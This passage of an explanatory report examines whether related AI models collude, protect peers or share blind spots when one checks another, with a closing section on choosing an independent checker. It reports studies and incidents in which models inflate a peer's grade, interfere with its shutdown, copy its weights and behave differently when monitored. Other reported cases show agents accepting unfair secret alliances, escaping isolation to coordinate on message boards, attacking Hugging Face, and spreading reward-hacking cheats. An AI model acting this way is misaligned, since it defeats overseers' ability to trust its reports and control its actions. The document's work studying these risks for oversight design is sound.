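The models' own ratings made the largest difference on the exam, where the calculated scores led to almost no cooperation. On the other questions, the ratings changed the payoffs only slightly or not at all.

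Models also paid little attention to what a score measured. They responded similarly whether the researchers said it came from moral dilemmas, personality questions or an exam. Only DeepSeek and Gemma usually ignored scores from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%.

Siblings might overestimate their likeness even more. Their explanations could share a structure and stock phrases, especially if the firm had adapted both from one chat model. The auditor might infer from this that the coder would make the same decision about reporting, even though their different role training could have made them differ on that decision. None of these experiments tested siblings, so this is a conjecture.

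Siblings could still collude if they mistakenly believed they were alike. Suppose the true similarity is 30%, but both siblings believe it is 80%. If both accept the evidential argument, both keep quiet and get 2 points each. If only the auditor overestimates the similarity, it keeps quiet while the coder reports, and it gets nothing. A firm that had measured large differences between its specialists therefore couldn't assume that they would treat each other as different. It might reduce the risk by not showing each specialist the other's reasoning, though an auditor may need that reasoning to find certain flaws.

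### Protecting a peer

A model might also pass up a gain because it gives weight to its partner's payoff. Suppose the auditor acts as though each of the coder's points were worth w of its own. If the coder keeps quiet, silence is worth 2 + 2w to the auditor and reporting is worth 3. If the coder reports, silence is worth 3w and reporting is worth 1 + w. Silence is better in both cases when w is above one half, even if the two models reason in completely different ways.

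Models sometimes protect other models without being asked. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks such as grading another model's work, where following the instructions would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model instead, for instance by inflating its grade or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more often for peers that had been cooperative in the past, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

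*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a peer with a good record in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know the cause. The models might have been playing a role, copying patterns in their training data or applying an overly broad idea of harm from their safety training.

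The main comparison was between peers with good, mixed and bad records, so it doesn't show whether models protect siblings more than strangers. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI, which makes loyalty to other AIs a less likely explanation. A model might still treat a sibling better than it treats a person or another AI, but it evidently doesn't need a common ancestor to protect someone.

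The replication also tested three successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, taken after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final stage. The rates for four kinds of protective misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Although the total barely changed, unauthorised copying of the peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving differently when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

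These versions share a base, but they are successive stages of one model rather than specialists, and each knew its peer only from a description of the peer's record. If role training had a similar effect, the coder and the auditor might both keep a protective tendency but show it in different ways. A test for only one kind of misconduct could then wrongly suggest that one of them had lost the tendency.

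Peer protection also depends on the model and the setup. In the replication, smaller Qwen3.5 models generally showed more of it than larger ones. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Some Gemini results differed from the original ones by more than 20 points, so the exact rates are less reliable than the general finding.

### When someone offers a chance to collude

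The clearest test of willingness is to offer a model an optional way to collude and see whether it accepts. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested 12 models this way in two four-player games. They offered a player a private advantage, either a message channel or helpful hints, to share with one partner of its choice. They stated in the offer that this would be unfair to the other players, and both partners had to agree before either could use it.

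Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of these offers. Most still did without the instruction to maximise their points, although GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints only 14% of the time. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on whether the wording of the offer makes clear what is wrong with it. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, but when the researchers described the same advantages neutrally, Qwen accepted 58% of offers of the channel and 90% of offers of the hints, while Claude accepted 100% and 49%. A reminder about ethics cut acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less.

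Common ancestry was not necessary for an alliance. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all readily proposed alliances with models from other developers. In the games with smaller models, Zeng and Rudzicz report successful alliances between a Mistral model and a Llama or Qwen model, in which the partners protected each other and pulled ahead of the other players. The study mainly compared offers and wordings rather than related and unrelated models, so it doesn't show whether a sibling would have been a more attractive partner.

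GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's invitations led to an alliance. This supports Drexler's point that collusion is fragile when it needs everyone's consent.

Shared ancestry could make siblings more or less likely to both agree to collude, even without any loyalty between them. Suppose the coder and the auditor would each accept half of all offers. If their decisions were independent, they would both accept the same offer a quarter of the time. If they had inherited the same reaction to particular wordings, they would accept and refuse the same offers, so they would both accept half the time. An auditor trained to recognise an unfair arrangement even when it was described neutrally could refuse offers that the coder accepted, so their decisions would no longer match.

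## Have related models colluded in practice, or when one checks another?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although their instructions didn't allow it. Most were copies of one model. None of the well-documented cases of this kind involves differently fine-tuned models known to share a base model, so the evidence on such models comes mostly from experiments on how cheating spreads and how often models make the same mistakes.

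### The message boards of 2026

The fullest account of the attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

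Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A few described this as altruistic, while others reasoned that they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own chances. METR also had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 and a wish to help peers or strengthen the group in 21. Most therefore had a reason to cooperate that didn't depend on loyalty to copies of themselves.

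In September, Sydney Von Arx and other researchers described a separate case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used a German wiki for programmers as a message board. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 self-chosen names. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions.

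OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and that it had acted in good faith in disclosing relevant incidents. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for disclosing similar events, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but much of it has not been independently confirmed, and most of the newly found sites have no established link to any company.

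### What shared weights can explain

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The two could share a base model, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI redacted some of METR's account of the research model's training.

Shared weights could explain some of what METR saw. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone, perhaps because they were "instances of the same or similar AIs" working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have thought of personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Copies in the laboratory wiki game met in a similar way, by each choosing what stood out. But both agents that thought of mailboxes were dealing with an overcrowded board, and unrelated models might have thought of the same fix.

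The incident doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the agents had similar instructions, tasks and obstacles as well as shared weights. One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that training alone could have produced the cooperation. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to look for the causes of such incidents by rerunning the models in similar situations and testing the effect of removing parts of their training data. The most useful rerun for testing whether shared ancestry matters would replace half the agents with an unrelated model and keep the tasks the same.

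The participation rate can also mislead, because it mostly describes copies that were already inclined to break the rules. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in, but only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI started ever used the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. One agent on the board still called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

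Agents in a Google DeepMind project were more divided, despite their common origin. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents that were told not to cheat while working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One found a way to exploit the grading program, and the method spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

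The agents in each of these cases had much the same job. A coder and an auditor would have different prompts, tasks and rewards, so the incidents don't show whether sharing a base model would lead them to cooperate.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests demanded a wrong answer. Agents could fail that test or report it, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass it. Most of the results come from copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

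In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents seem to have taken both permission and a method from the record. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the recorded acceptance mattered, but most agents still used the method. Permission alone led some agents to cheat. Of 68 lone agents told that code would be accepted if it passed the tests, 30 cheated with nothing to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

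The copies didn't favour a cheat for being their own. All 84 agents copied it when the record listed it as a teammate's work, but only 72 did when the record listed it as their own earlier attempt. However, they copied real cheats by other agents far more often than cheats the experimenters had written (48 of 84 cases, compared with 11). Code written by another copy may have seemed more familiar, or it may just have been more convincing.

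Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

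Vaid also showed the cheat to other OpenAI models and to two open models from other families, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and they all cheated more often than they did alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These agents read a record that already contained the cheat, so the result doesn't show how the cheat would spread in a live team of different models.

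Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing siblings in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained a model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B until it learned to cheat, then gave samples of its code to other coders as references. One of these coders used the same Qwen model without the training that led to cheating, so the two were siblings or nearly so. The table shows the highest rate at which each coder reproduced the cheat.

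| Coder that read the cheating model's code | Highest share of its programs that cheated |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the close relative | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same developer | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% |

The close relative, a small Qwen model, hardly ever copied the cheat, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did. This doesn't mean that being related makes a model less likely to cheat. Hu and colleagues note that a coder needs both the skill and the willingness to copy a cheat, and the Qwen model may have lacked the skill. GPT-5.5 probably had the skill but still almost never cheated.

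In the same study, cheating also passed between roles when models that had learned to cheat as coders wrote plans that honest coders then carried out. Bad habits can therefore spread through a shared workspace between models with no common ancestor, much as they spread through precedent in the wiki game. Choosing an auditor from another company would not prevent this.

### When one model checks another

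In another of Vaid's experiments, a copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the team's code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Identical weights therefore didn't make the reviewer lenient, even though copies of this model had cheated 94% of the time as workers after seeing an accepted cheat. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers that read it then cheated, so rejection didn't stop the spread. Vaid suggests testing whether removing such code from the record would help.

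Hu and colleagues likewise found that fewer cheats got through when the coder itself or a separate verifier reviewed the code, although verifiers sometimes rejected honest work. These results show that related models can enforce a rule on one another when asked to, but not what a checker would do if it stood to gain from the other model's success.

METR's investigation is less reassuring. The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing without question. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another copy of Sol, asked to re-examine the case, suggested that the summary might even have overstated the problem,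 because the other agents had approved the change.

METR saw no specific evidence that Sol was lying but couldn't rule this out. Sol's leniency might have come from its relationship to the agents or from a general weakness of AI reviewers. Having an unrelated model analyse the same transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing a checker

A sibling is usually about as capable as the model it checks, but it may miss the same flaws. An unrelated model should be more independent, but the best one available might be weaker. The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for shared errors shows how an operator could weigh these. If the coder overlooks a share p₁ of flaws, the checker overlooks a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the checker will catch this share of the coder's mistakes:

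1 − [p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))] / p₁.

Suppose the coder overlooks 10% of flaws. The table compares five possible checkers, using the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across model families. The 0.80 in the last row is hypothetical.

| Checker | Share of flaws it overlooks | Correlation with the coder's errors | Share of the coder's mistakes it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
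| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 58% |
| Unrelated, equally good | 10% | 0.26 | 67% |
| Unrelated, weaker | 15% | 0.26 | 57% |
| Unrelated, much weaker | 20% | 0.26 | 49% |
| Sibling with very similar errors | 10% | 0.80 | 18% |

At the measured correlations, the unrelated checker is better unless it misses about 50% more flaws than the related one. If the sibling's errors were as similar to the coder's as in the last row, an unrelated model that missed twice as many flaws as the sibling would still catch more than twice as many of the coder's mistakes. The right choice therefore depends on how similar the two siblings' errors are, so an average for model families isn't enough to decide. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across model pairs and datasets.

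Unrelated models' errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. The rate was 14 percentage points higher for pairs with the same developer and architecture, and 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

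On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the same increase in accuracy added 13.5 points, while having the same developer added only 2. In 2025, Goel and colleagues also found, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, a firm may therefore gain less independence by buying its checker from another developer.

Models from different companies can also make almost identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who relies on developers' names to choose a checker could unknowingly pick a close relative of the model being checked.

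Studies from 2026 found similar overlap between leading models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as good as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters. With the models' mean correlation of 0.77, three of them are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1.

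Adding more checkers is therefore a poor substitute for finding a good one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so voting often failed to select the right one.

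A firm could measure how much its own models' mistakes overlap before choosing a checker. The simplest way would be to give the coder and each candidate the same programs with known flaws, and count the flaws that both miss. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works when nobody knows the right answers. The tester asks two models separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "this function checks its input" and "this function doesn't check its input". If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one mistake.

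This check for contradictions gives only a minimum estimate of shared errors, because two models can share a mistake without contradicting themselves. For example, a coder and an auditor that had learned the same false rule about security would probably apply it consistently, and the check would miss it. The result also depends on how readily the models say yes. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset.
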